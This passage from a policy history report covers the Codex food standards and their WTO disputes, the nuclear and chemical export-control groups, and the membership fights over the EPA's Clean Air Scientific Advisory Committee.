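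The panel that first heard the case treated "based on" and "conform to" as the same thing. This would have required every member to match the level of protection in Codex standards unless it could justify an exception. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this reading, reasoning that a rule can draw on a standard without following it in every respect, and that the negotiators had used different words in different paragraphs on purpose. The panel's reading would have turned Codex recommendations into binding law, and the judges would not assume that sovereign states had agreed to that without much clearer language. They also held that a government's choice of stricter protection under Article 3.3 is a right of its own, not an exception to a general duty to follow Codex.

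But the judges also held that a country using that right must satisfy Article 5.1. They defined the test generously, requiring a "rational relationship" between the measure and a risk assessment. The government need not do the assessment itself or show that the risk reaches any minimum size, and it may rely on a respectable minority of scientists. The assessment can also cover the danger that farmers will misuse a drug or that inspectors will fail to catch them. The panel had excluded that danger as a matter of risk management, but the Appellate Body pointed out that the treaty never uses that term and said that risk includes what happens in "the real world where people live and work and die".

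The EC lost anyway, because its evidence was too general. It relied heavily on IARC reviews, which showed that the hormones as a class could cause cancer but did not examine the small residues left in meat from treated cattle. JECFA had examined those residues and found the use of the hormones safe. The EC's evidence of a hazard did not amount to an assessment of the risk from eating the meat. The same distinction allowed both aspartame findings to stand in 2023.

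One expert, George Lucier, estimated that of every million women in North America and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat from cattle given oestrogen as prescribed. The judges calculated that on this estimate up to 371 people in the EU might get cancer, but they set the estimate aside because Lucier had not studied residues in meat himself. The EC might have done better with its argument about misuse of the drugs, but it had never assessed that risk.

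Both sides could claim something from the ruling. The EU stressed the part that recognised a government's "sovereign and autonomous right" to set its own level of protection, as reported in Food Law News, a bulletin from the University of Reading. It kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States put punitive duties on about $117 million of European goods a year, and Canada on about C$11 million. A settlement in 2009 gave the Americans a quota for hormone-free beef instead. The presumption had made it more expensive to ignore Codex, but the EU, a rich importer, was willing to bear the expense.

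### Close votes on growth drugs

Governments had more reason to fight over a Codex limit once it could help an exporter in a trade dispute. In 1991 the commission voted down standards for the beef hormones. In July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect, it adopted them in a secret ballot by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The United States argued that JECFA had found the hormones safe and that a science-based body had to follow its scientists. European governments answered that consumers did not want the drugs and farmers did not need them. Within a year the United States brought a case at the WTO that relied on the new standards.

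At the same session the commission adopted a statement on the role of science. It instructed members to abstain from accepting a standard, without necessarily preventing its adoption, if they agreed on the health protection needed but disagreed about other considerations. This was a sensible compromise while acceptance was voluntary, but it was less reassuring to a government that expected the standard to come up in a trade dispute.

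The next fight concerned ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. JECFA had based its ADI on a study of six men, in whom a dose of 67 micrograms per kilogram had no effect on the heart. It divided by 50 and rounded down to 1 microgram per kilogram, or 60 micrograms a day for someone weighing 60 kilograms. To turn an ADI into residue limits, JECFA assumes that people eat a great deal of meat every day: 300 grams of muscle, 100 of liver and 50 of kidney. At the limits it recommended, which UN News (2012) gave as 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney, the daily total would be:

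3 + 4 + 4.5 = 11.5 micrograms

That is about a fifth of the allowance. JECFA also counts fat and the drug's breakdown products, which use up more of it.

The European Food Safety Authority objected in 2009 that six volunteers were too few to support any acceptable daily intake (ADI). China was concerned that the calculation left out pig lungs and intestines, which people there eat. JECFA reviewed Chinese data on those tissues in 2010 and kept its recommendation.

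In 2011 members voted 68 to 59 against putting the limits to a secret vote, and the matter stalled. The office of the US trade representative complained in a statement that politics should not cloud the decisions of a food safety authority. A year later the commission adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

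Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the vote a big win for American, Brazilian and Canadian trade interests, because a Codex limit would make it easier to challenge countries that banned the drug. The EU had banned growth promoters and meat produced with them since 1996. According to the Council of the EU's *Ractopamine* (2012), China, India and Russia were among the countries that sided with the EU. In October 2012 the EU's ministers formally regretted the result in conclusions reprinted by 3tres3 (2012), a pig industry website. They objected that the limits had passed by two votes rather than by consensus, which they called a fundamental principle of the organisation.

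The winners gained less than either side expected. The EU and China kept their bans, and no exporter appears to have brought a WTO case against either. In 2019 Tyson and JBS, two of the largest American pork producers, followed China's ban rather than the Codex limit and stopped using ractopamine in their own supply so that they could sell there.

At the same 2012 session, members put zilpaterol, a similar drug for cattle, on JECFA's list for evaluation, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). Members argued over the drug for eleven years. In November 2022 the commission voted to advance the proposed limits for zilpaterol to an intermediate stage but voted down a rule change that would have let it complete the process at that session, Food Law News (2022) reported. The EU, Britain, Russia, Saudi Arabia and China opposed the limits,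 and the United States, Chile, Uruguay and Zimbabwe supported them, according to Food Safety News (2023).

In November 2023 the chairman, Steve Wearne, told members that he sensed impatience to settle the question. They voted first on whether to proceed and then on the limits, which passed by 88 to 49 with 11 abstentions (Food Safety News, 2023). By then the EU hardly disputed JECFA's toxicology. It objected mainly to giving healthy animals drugs just to make them grow, which it considered bad for the animals and unwanted by consumers. The American delegates reported to the US Department of Agriculture that a wide majority had defended the scientific basis of Codex decisions.

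Codex adopts the great majority of its texts without a vote. The contested votes concern a small class of drugs that some societies reject whatever the toxicology shows. Trade law did not create these disputes, since hormones had already divided the commission in 1991, when the result had no legal consequences. The disputes did not simply grow more bitter after the WTO was founded either, as the share of votes in favour rose from 51 per cent for ractopamine to 64 per cent for zilpaterol. But trade law made it harder for countries that lost a vote to ignore a standard they disliked.

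### Who takes part, and who checks the work

Critics have long said that food companies have too much influence over Codex. The best-known count is in *Cracking the Codex*, a 1993 report by the National Food Alliance, a British coalition of health and consumer groups. It found that about a quarter of the more than 2,500 people who took part in Codex meetings between 1989 and 1991 came from industry, and about 1 per cent from public interest groups. Many of the industry participants sat in national delegations, where they had no votes of their own but helped to write their governments' positions.

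The count is evidence of access but not of control. The large votes on growth drugs followed national trade interests, and companies were active on both sides of the Atlantic. JECFA also depends on industry for data. It runs no laboratory, so most of the toxicology studies it reads come from manufacturers seeking approval. In the 1970s American regulators found faults in some of the aspartame studies submitted by its maker, G.D. Searle, and delayed approval for years while outside pathologists rechecked them. A company has obvious reasons to test its own product leniently, though few others would pay for a two-year study of a sweetener.

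FAO and WHO responded to some of this after an outside evaluation in 2002. They set up a trust fund to help poorer countries send delegates, and in 2003 Codex adopted principles that separate the scientists who assess a risk from the officials who manage it. JECFA's experts must declare their interests. None of these steps gave consumer groups seats in proportion to those of companies, or gave JECFA the money to commission its own studies.

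The sequel to the hormone case raised a different worry at the WTO, about scientists judging criticism of their own work. In 2003 the EC replaced its old law with a permanent ban on one hormone, oestradiol, and a provisional ban on the other five. It said it now had a proper risk assessment and that American and Canadian sanctions should end. The United States and Canada disagreed, and a new panel chose scientists to advise it. Two of them, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had served on JECFA when it evaluated the hormones. Boisseau had chaired the 1999 session, and Boobis had helped write its report.

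The panel asked both men whether the EC's assessment showed any danger from the meat, and both said it did not. Boisseau judged the assessment against JECFA's own ADIs, although the EC had argued that JECFA's method was unsuited to hormones and its data were out of date. When an American representative asked whether there was enough science to complete an assessment, Boobis said he could speak for JECFA, which had thought there was.

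The panel said it had needed people who understood JECFA's reports, and that scientists are used to revising their views when new evidence appears. Canada added that JECFA works by consensus, so its conclusions can't be attributed to any one member. In October 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, and held that consulting the two men had denied the EC a fair hearing. It accepted that both were highly qualified and entitled to strong views, but said that anyone in their position would tend to compare the European assessment with JECFA's and defend the one they had helped to produce. It also said that a joint conclusion still reflects the views of the people who joined in it, and that someone who had served as chairman would have had particular influence.

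The judges disqualified Boobis because he had been involved in the original assessment, but they dismissed the EC's objection to his funding from the drug industry. The EC had complained that the panel did not check whether the companies concerned had links to makers of veterinary drugs or the hormones. The judges rejected this complaint because the EC had presented no evidence of such links itself.

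This ruling left JECFA's standing intact in most disputes. It applied to a case where a government had openly rejected a JECFA assessment and the panel then asked JECFA's scientists to evaluate the government's alternative. It could make advisers harder to find, because few toxicologists know a given drug well and many of them have worked for JECFA. The judges acknowledged the difficulty but put fairness first. According to Food Law News (2008), the EC told a WTO meeting that November that the ruling was among the most important the Appellate Body had given, and that members could challenge the science underlying an international standard. The EC did not win the case outright, because the judges could not decide from the record whether the new ban was lawful, and the sanctions continued.

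### After the American departure from WHO

President Trump ordered the United States out of WHO on 20 January 2025, and his administration declared the withdrawal complete on 22 January 2026, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026). The legality is disputed. Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law, told Fortune (2026) that the country had joined through an act of Congress and needed another to leave. Dawn's *Departing US still owes money, says WHO chief* (2026) reports that WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in April that the exit depended on the United States paying what it owed, which it had not done.

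The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), reports that the American withdrawal left WHO $1.3 billion short. JECFA was already affected by the loss of donors. In September 2025 its secretariat told Food Safety News (2025) that it had to reduce operations, and that WHO would have to consider assessing fewer additives and holding fewer, shorter meetings. The trust fund for poorer countries was also in serious financial difficulty. Codex cannot make up for this, because without a JECFA evaluation its members have no agreed science on which to base a new limit. A shortage of money can therefore block a limit, just as a vote can.

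The United States did not leave Codex. Any country that belongs to either parent agency can join, so the United States can take part as a member of FAO. Fortin feared in *What a U.S. withdrawal from the WHO means* that the ban on contact with WHO would extend to Codex meetings and hand influence to the EU, Russia and China. So far it hasn't. In February 2026 the government announced in the Federal Register that it would attend a Codex committee on testing methods "as a member country of Codex". That spring the committee on veterinary drug residues met in Minneapolis, according to FAO (2026).

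About 600 delegates from 119 countries attended the full commission in July 2026, in Geneva or online. *Codex Alimentarius*, an account of the session by the law firm Keller and Heckman, reports that the United States entered reservations about a vanilla standard and became a co-chair of a working group on foods made with new technologies. WHO's representative wanted to send back new guidelines on relaxing food labeling rules in emergencies, partly because they could apply to infant formula, but the governments adopted them. The only formal vote reported was a secret ballot in which Spain beat South Korea to host the fish committee.

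The WTO's Appellate Body, which gave Codex limits much of their force, can no longer hear cases. It needs three members to do so, and its membership fell below that in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers. A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, and because no one can hear the appeal, the panel's ruling does not become binding. The EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead. The United States has not joined them, so it can win a panel case for its exporters with the support of a Codex limit and still be unable to enforce the ruling.

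## Nuclear, chemical and biological export lists since 1971: the Zangger Committee, Nuclear Suppliers Group and Australia Group

Nuclear export controls began with a treaty that had no list of controlled goods, whereas Codex wrote food standards for three decades before a trade treaty gave them legal weight. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and its other members promise never to acquire such weapons. Article III.2 bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, to any country without nuclear weapons unless the material is under **safeguards**. These are the accounting checks and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

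The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared". A reactor vessel clearly qualifies, but a pump that would work equally well in a chemical plant might not. A government that read the phrase narrowly could let its companies sell equipment that stricter governments would block.

### The first trigger list

In 1971 a group of 15 supplier states began meeting in Vienna to settle which nuclear exports the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) covered. The group became known as the Zangger Committee, after its chairman, the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. In 1972 the states agreed on two memoranda, according to a paper the committee submitted to this year's NPT review conference (Zangger Committee, 2026). One lists materials such as uranium, thorium and plutonium. The other lists equipment, and now covers reactors and the plants that enrich uranium, make fuel, produce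 heavy water or extract plutonium from spent fuel.

The committee decided that its status was informal and its decisions would not be binding. Instead, each government told the others in writing that it would apply the memoranda through its own export laws. Most also sent identical letters to the head of the IAEA, who circulated them to all the agency's members on 3 September 1974 as INFCIRC/209.

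The Zangger Committee's list is called the **trigger list** because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. The list sets conditions on exports but does not ban them. If a company wants to sell reactor fuel rods to a country outside the NPT, its government may license the sale only if the buyer promises not to use the material in a nuclear explosive, accepts IAEA inspection of it, and agrees to re-export it only on the same terms.

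The Zangger Committee has kept adding detail to its export list, while the wording of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has not changed. The committee added heavy water plants in 1978 and gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it, in 1984. Its largest expansion, in 1994, was mostly of enrichment equipment.

### India's test and a gap of thirteen years

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, before INFCIRC/209 had appeared. It had made the plutonium in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. Canada had agreed to supply the reactor before the IAEA existed, and no safeguards applied to it. India had not joined the NPT.

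That July, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, and his planning staff came up with the idea of a new meeting of suppliers, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), which draws on British and American archives. The Zangger Committee was unsuitable because its list interpreted the NPT, which France, a large exporter, had refused to join. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany therefore met in London in 1975 as the first members of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

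The suppliers soon agreed on a trigger list of their own and on most of the terms of sale, including physical protection for nuclear material and restraint in selling enrichment and plutonium-extraction technology. They disagreed about how much of a buyer's nuclear industry should be open to inspection. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted **full-scope safeguards**, which cover every nuclear site in the country, but France would not accept them as a condition of sale. If inspections covered only imported items, a buyer could run an imported reactor under inspection and build a bomb with material from another, uninspected plant.

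Fifteen governments published the guidelines in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254, without that condition. By then the group had stopped meeting. French officials feared that developing countries would think the suppliers were ganging up on them, and President Carter's administration had moved its effort to a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. The full group did not meet again until March 1991.

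Pakistan built its enrichment programme in the interval. As early as 1976 British officials knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices common in lifts. A high-frequency type can also run uranium centrifuges. Inverters were not specially designed for nuclear use, so they were on no trigger list. Pakistan had working centrifuges in 1978, the year Britain put inverters under its own export control. Britain then asked other countries that made them, one at a time, to do the same.

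Stewart argues that if the group had kept meeting, it would probably have become the main place to coordinate controls on such goods. Members might still have resisted a list. In October 1978 Britain's trade department accepted the control on inverters only reluctantly, because it worried about damage to ordinary trade.

### Iraq and the goods with two uses

Iraq's weapons programmes led to two more sets of lists. In its 1980s war with Iran, Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents, some made with chemicals and equipment it had bought legally from Western companies. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink and is also one step away from mustard gas. In 1985 Australia brought together 15 countries to align their export controls. The Australia Group now includes 42 countries and the European Union, according to Australian foreign minister Penny Wong's statement *40th Anniversary of the Australia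 Group*.

The Australia Group's lists cover chemical ingredients for weapons, equipment for making chemicals, equipment for growing microbes, human, animal and plant pathogens, and toxins, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation. Members require a licence for listed goods and refuse it if they suspect a weapons programme, though they are not obliged to refuse a sale.

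After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, a member of the NPT. Iraq had bought ordinary industrial goods that no nuclear list covered and used them to make equipment that would have been on the trigger list. In response, the NSG reconvened in The Hague. A working group met four times in nine months to draft a list of dual-use goods, and the members adopted it in Warsaw in April 1992. France, which joined the NPT that August, had dropped its old objection to requiring full-scope safeguards, so at the same meeting the members made them a condition of new trigger-list exports to countries without nuclear weapons.

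A dual-use item does not trigger safeguards, so the exporting government has to judge whether the buyer will misuse it, for instance by checking that the item suits the buyer's declared use. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, gives the example of the heavy shielding windows through which technicians watch radioactive material being handled. Hospitals and laboratories use such windows, and a weapons laboratory could too, so the list entry uses technical criteria to cover only the more advanced kinds.

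Members also tell one another when they refuse a dual-use sale. Another member that receives the same order must consult the country that refused before approving it. Otherwise the buyer could try one exporter after another. Since 2004 the guidelines have also called for "catch-all" controls, which let a government stop the sale of an unlisted item if it has reason to think the item is meant for a nuclear weapon.

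### How outsiders come to be bound

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines do not legally bind its 48 member governments or anyone else. Each member puts the list into its own law and decides its own export licences, and nobody inspects how well it does so.

Many states outside the groups nevertheless copy their lists. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons but does not supply a list. Writing one takes specialists that most governments lack, and Reitmann reports that many states copy a European Union regulation that combines the lists of all the main export control groups. A state can also declare that it adheres to a group's guidelines. In 2025 Albania and Montenegro did this with the Australia Group, the first states to do so since Kazakhstan ten years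 earlier. Adherence confers no rights or privileges, at least in the NSG, so an adhering state accepts future changes without a vote on them.

The Security Council has gone further and made the lists compulsory. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, Resolution 1718 banned supplying the country with goods on lists that included the NSG's. That December, Resolution 1737 barred sales to Iran of items in named sections of INFCIRC/254. Every UN member must obey such resolutions, including the large majority that had no part in writing the lists. But the resolutions cited particular editions, so when the suppliers changed a list, the sanctions stayed the same until the Council acted again, as it did for North Korea in 2009.

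The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran replaced the ban with a procurement channel through which the Council approved nuclear-related sales case by case. The channel's coordinator briefed the NSG from 2016 to 2025. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the deal to bring back the older sanctions, which Russia and China reject as invalid.

Nuclear inspection agreements also draw on the NSG's trigger list. Under the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, a state must report its exports of the equipment listed in Annex II, which the IAEA based on the trigger list. Only the IAEA's board can amend the annex, so it does not change automatically when the NSG changes its list.

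The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty with its own list of chemicals, which can be compared with the Australia Group's. It sorts chemicals into schedules, and those on Schedule 1 face the tightest limits. In 2018, after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1. Russia, which denied Britain's accusation that it was responsible for the poisoning, proposed its own additions. The treaty's members adopted revised versions of both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020.

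One country cannot easily block a change to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a country objects, the proposal goes to a conference of all the members, which can pass it by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. The Australia Group cannot fall back on a vote, but it can amend its lists at a single meeting. The change to Schedule 1 took well over a year and then bound more than 190 states, including Russia.

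### India's waiver and Pakistan's reactors

The worst political fights in the NSG have been about who may buy, rather than what belongs on the list. In July 2005 President George W. Bush agreed with India's prime minister to open civil nuclear trade. India had never joined the NPT and had tested weapons again in 1998, so it could not meet the full-scope safeguards condition. The United States asked the NSG for a waiver. The group works by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until the last days before it adopted the waiver in September 2008.

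The NSG's exemption for India allows members to sell it listed goods for civil sites under IAEA safeguards. India had promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, sign an Additional Protocol, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and follow the NSG's guidelines. Supporters pointed out that inspectors would see more of India's industry than before. Critics objected that a country which had built a bomb with imported peaceful technology was getting a benefit that other states had earned by giving up nuclear weapons. The critics have since had some support from complaints, cited by Reitmann, that India's civilian and military facilities remain partly entangled, with nuclear material passing between them.

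The waiver did not make India a member. Some governments think admitting India would strengthen controls. Others reply that India already follows the guidelines, and that admitting a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT would contradict the group's principles. Pakistan has also applied, and members have failed to reach consensus on either application.

China sold reactors to Pakistan without asking the NSG for a waiver. The group's guidelines exempt supply agreements made before the full-scope rule of 1992, and China claimed that exemption for its sales when it joined in 2004. Other members objected that the document China relied on was not a supply agreement. Russia had earlier met the same objection when it made a similar claim for its exports of fuel and equipment to India. China built a second reactor at Chashma anyway, and later added two more there and two near Karachi. The NSG takes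 no collective decisions on licences, so the members who disagreed could only object.

The consensus rule therefore made the exception for India hard to obtain, but it did not stop a member from granting itself an exception by interpreting an old clause broadly.

### Sellers who write the rules for buyers

Developing countries have complained since the 1970s that a closed group of sellers sets the conditions for its customers. The NPT promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, but they have to meet conditions that most of them had no part in setting, and the NSG meets in private. The waiver for India strengthened the complaint, because India is outside the treaty but got easier trade terms than the treaty's members did.

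The suppliers reply in their own account of the group, which the IAEA reproduced in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). They acknowledge the complaint about participation and answer that confidential meetings make it easier to reach consensus. They add that few NPT members have ever been refused a listed item, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Most NSG members also import nuclear goods and have to give the same assurances as any other buyer.

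Some outside evidence supports the claim about trade. Reitmann found no evidence of unnecessary restrictions in a 2022 report by the UN secretary-general. That year, export controls applied to about 2 per cent of the European Union's exports, and governments blocked 0.04 per cent. Those figures cover all controlled goods, not only nuclear ones, and they leave out orders that buyers never placed because they expected a refusal. They also bear only on the complaint about lost trade, and not on the objection some countries have to being given no say.

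Membership is open in principle to any supplier that meets the criteria, but not to countries that only buy. Namibia, a large uranium exporter, decided in 2025 to lobby for admission, according to *Namibia to join Nuclear Suppliers Group* in the Windhoek Express.

### List changes since 2022

The nuclear lists have kept changing since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, even though both countries' delegates sit in the same meetings, which decide by consensus. Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi, on behalf of the Chair*, told the NPT review conference in May that the NSG had adopted changes after each of its 2023, 2024 and 2025 plenaries. In Cape Town in 2025, members revised the entry for turboexpanders, machines that chill a gas by letting it expand. They changed the temperature range to match how the machines run and added helium to the gases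 covered, according to slides from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026). The IAEA published three years of changes on 21 April 2026.

The Zangger Committee amended its list in November 2025 to make clear that it controls exports of heavy water only when it is for use in reactors. The committee issued its paper to the review conference in the names of all 39 members, including Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States.

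The Australia Group revised its lists at its 2024 plenary. When it met in Paris in June 2026, its members updated the lists again, discussed how artificial intelligence might affect chemical and biological weapons, and condemned the use of riot-control agents against Ukrainian troops, according to the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2026).

SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by a Stockholm peace research institute, calls the updates across the export control groups incremental. They still contrast with the Wassenaar Arrangement, where a Russian veto blocked several additions that year.

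Membership explains the Australia Group's record, since neither Russia nor China belongs to it. Both belong to the nuclear groups, and the most likely explanation for those groups' record is that Russia loses little when a nuclear list gets longer. The trigger list's safeguards conditions apply to exports to countries without nuclear weapons, and Stewart found that Britain, too, worked to keep the guidelines from hampering its own weapons programme. All five recognised nuclear powers have an interest in preventing a sixth. Russia could lose more from a longer list of advanced electronics or machine tools, because its own factories may need those goods. The nuclear lists also interpret a treaty obligation that Russia accepted in 1970, and many of the revisions only clarify the wording of existing entries.

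Members have blocked each other on other matters. They have not agreed to give the IAEA their records of refused sales, partly because some worry about commercial secrets. Reitmann reports that they now share less information with one another as relations worsen. This gives a buyer turned away by one member a better chance of finding another that does not know about the refusal.

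## Air quality limits since 1977: the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee and the politics of membership

A government that departs from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines may hear complaints from other members, but no court will require it to explain why. American air pollution law gives its experts more protection by requiring the government to explain departures from their advice. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on six common pollutants in outdoor air, with advice from the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC). Congress created the seven-member committee by law in 1977 but did not protect the members' seats, and each administration since 2017 has changed the membership.

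### Seven members and a five-year cycle

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA administrator, a presidential appointee, must set a limit for each pollutant that is "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the administrator may not consider cost. Scientists have found no safe level for ozone or fine particles, and ICRP assumes there is none for radiation, so research alone can't determine the limit.

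The EPA administrator must review every standard at least once every five years. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears all challenges to these standards, described the steps in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). EPA staff gather the research into a long survey, the Integrated Science Assessment. The committee reviews the science and the existing standard and recommends any changes, in practice as a range of numbers. Its deadline falls about a year before the administrator's. The administrator then proposes a standard, takes public comments and issues a final rule. If the rule "differs in any important respect" from the committee's recommendations, EPA must publish its reasons.

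The administrator appoints all seven people on the committee. They must include a member of the National Academy of Sciences, a physician and someone from a state air pollution agency (Environmental Protection Network, *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members' Comments for the Public Meeting*, 2026).

The duty to explain matters because judges defer heavily to EPA on scientific questions. Without it, a health group that thought a standard too weak would have to persuade three judges that the agency's scientists were wrong. The duty lets the group cite an official expert committee that reached a different conclusion and show where EPA's reasons fail to answer it. A company that thinks a standard too strict has a harder case if the committee recommended that standard.

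### How the duty has worked in court

*EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), a post by a lawyer at the American firm Foley Hoag, repeats his earlier claim that agreement with the committee is "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for a standard to survive in court. This claim can be checked against six decisions. The particle figures are annual limits in micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³), and the ozone figures are eight-hour limits in parts per billion (ppb).

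| Decision | What the committee advised | What EPA did | What the D.C. Circuit did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, 2006 | 13 to 14 | Kept 15 | Sent the limit back in 2009 |
| Ozone, 2008 | 60 to 70 | Chose 75 | Upheld the health limit in 2013 |
| Fine particles, 2013 | 11 to 13 | Chose 12 | Upheld it in 2014 |
| Ozone, 2015 | 60 to 70, preferably below 70 | Chose 70 | Upheld the health limit in 2019 |
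| Fine particles, 2020 | No consensus | Kept 12 | Never ruled |
| Fine particles, 2024 | 8 to 10 (majority), 10 to 11 (minority) | Chose 9 | Upheld it in 2026 |

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across. They come from wildfires, engines, power plants and farms, and researchers have linked them to heart disease and early death. In 2006 the administrator, Stephen Johnson, cut the daily limit by nearly half but left the annual limit at 15 micrograms per cubic metre. The Tehran Times' *Scientists question U.S. air pollution decision* reported that all seven members of the committee wrote to him in protest. Of the 22 people on the committee and its particle panel, 20 had favoured a lower annual limit. Of the remaining two, one had worked for General Motors for many years and one had been president of a toxicology institute funded by chemical companies. Rogene Henderson,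 who chaired the committee, thought those two "did present the industry viewpoint", though she expected them to say that they relied on science.

EPA answered that Johnson had fully considered the panel's advice. In February 2009 the D.C. Circuit found that EPA had not adequately explained how an annual limit of 15 would protect people against short bursts of pollution, or protect vulnerable groups such as children from illness. The judges left 15 in force while the agency reconsidered, and EPA did not publish the lower limit of 12 until January 2013, almost four years after the ruling.

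Johnson departed from the committee's advice on ozone too, and this time EPA won. The committee had unanimously recommended 60 to 70 ppb, and he chose 75. The D.C. Circuit wanted to know why the committee had picked its range, and could not tell how far it was reporting a scientific finding and how far it was judging what margin of safety would be wise. EPA has to meet a scientific finding with scientific reasons. On the margin of safety, Congress gave the judgement to the administrator, and the court let the health limit stand. (It sent back the separate standard that protects crops and other vegetation.)

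The next ozone committee separated its scientific findings from its policy advice. In 2014 it found that the science supported any limit from 60 to 70 parts per billion, but as policy advice it urged EPA to go below 70, which might leave too little margin of safety. The administrator, Gina McCarthy, chose 70. The court upheld that limit in 2019 because it was within the range the science supported and she was free to reject the policy advice. The committee's vaguer advice had not bound EPA in 2008 either, and the separation in 2014 made it easy to see which part the agency could ignore.

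The ozone cases count against the first half of the lawyer's claim, because EPA twice departed from some of the committee's advice and its health standard survived in court both times. The second half has held up better. The court upheld both particle limits that fell within the committee's range, in 2014 and 2026. The 2024 rule also departed from the committee's advice in one respect, because EPA kept the existing daily limit for fine particles when most of the committee wanted a lower one. A court is most likely to reject a departure when EPA explains it poorly, as it did in 2006.

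### The fight over who sits

The committee's seven members cannot cover toxicology, epidemiology, atmospheric chemistry, exposure and medicine for every pollutant, so for decades EPA added a panel of specialists on the pollutant under review (Science Times, *Scientists are Criticizing the Science of EPA's Clean Air Standards*, 2019). The panel gave its advice through the seven members, who signed the final letter.

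In October 2017 EPA administrator Scott Pruitt barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from the agency's advisory committees. He argued that scientists who received money from EPA could not judge its work independently, and said that members of three committees had received $77 million in grants over three years. Critics replied that the leading academics in the field held the grants because they had won them in open competition. The ban did not apply to consultants or employees of the companies EPA regulates, and it exempted state agencies that received EPA money.

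Pruitt's complaint has some merit, though grants are not the best example of the problem. Academics on the committee sometimes assess research that includes their own papers, and the WTO's Appellate Body had raised a similar concern when JECFA's scientists judged a challenge to JECFA's work. But recommending a stricter limit does not increase a member's EPA grant, whereas a stricter limit can cost a steel company a great deal. In 2020 a federal court in New York struck down the ban, and the D.C. Circuit held separately that EPA had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier view of grants. The agency dropped the policy.

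By then Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, had disbanded the particle panel. In October 2018 he gave the review to the seven members alone, most of them new. EPA said this would help it finish on time. The committee's chairman was Louis Anthony Cox, a risk consultant from Denver. On 11 April 2019 Cox wrote to Wheeler that the committee lacked the expertise to advise on the particle standards. Wheeler appointed a dozen consultants whom the members could question, but he did not bring the panel back.

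In October 2019, the Union of Concerned Scientists hosted 20 scientists from the dismissed panel near Washington for a public meeting on the same drafts that the official committee was reading. They sent EPA a consensus recommendation for an annual limit of 8 to 10. EPA had no legal duty to answer them, because the law requires an explanation only when the agency departs from the official committee's advice.

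In March 2021 President Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the entire committee. He said he wanted to "reverse deficiencies" in how the first Trump administration had taken scientific advice, including the grant ban and the missing panel. According to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*, EPA also described the change as a way to undo industry influence. Cox had allegedly taken money from an oil lobbying group for his research on particles and disputed that they cause deaths. Republicans called the dismissals a "political purge". Regan reappointed two of the dismissed members, James Boylan of Georgia's environmental agency and Mark Frampton, a lung specialist, and restored the particle panel.

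Cox and Stanley Young, a statistician whom Regan had removed from a sister board, sued that October. They argued that the new committees broke a 1972 law on federal advisory committees because they were unbalanced and had no members from industry. In February 2022 a federal judge in Washington refused to halt the committees' work, and the air committee finished its particle review. Dismissed advisers had little legal recourse because the Clean Air Act leaves appointments to the administrator and does not restrict removals.

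### What different panels advised

These membership changes provide a rough natural experiment. The closest comparison comes from autumn 2019, when the dismissed panel and the official committee read the same EPA drafts. The panel agreed that 12 was too high, but the official committee split. Some members thought it was still too uncertain whether fine particles at these levels cause deaths and serious illness. Others pointed to studies that had found harm where levels were already below 12. The administrator sided with the members who thought the evidence was too uncertain.

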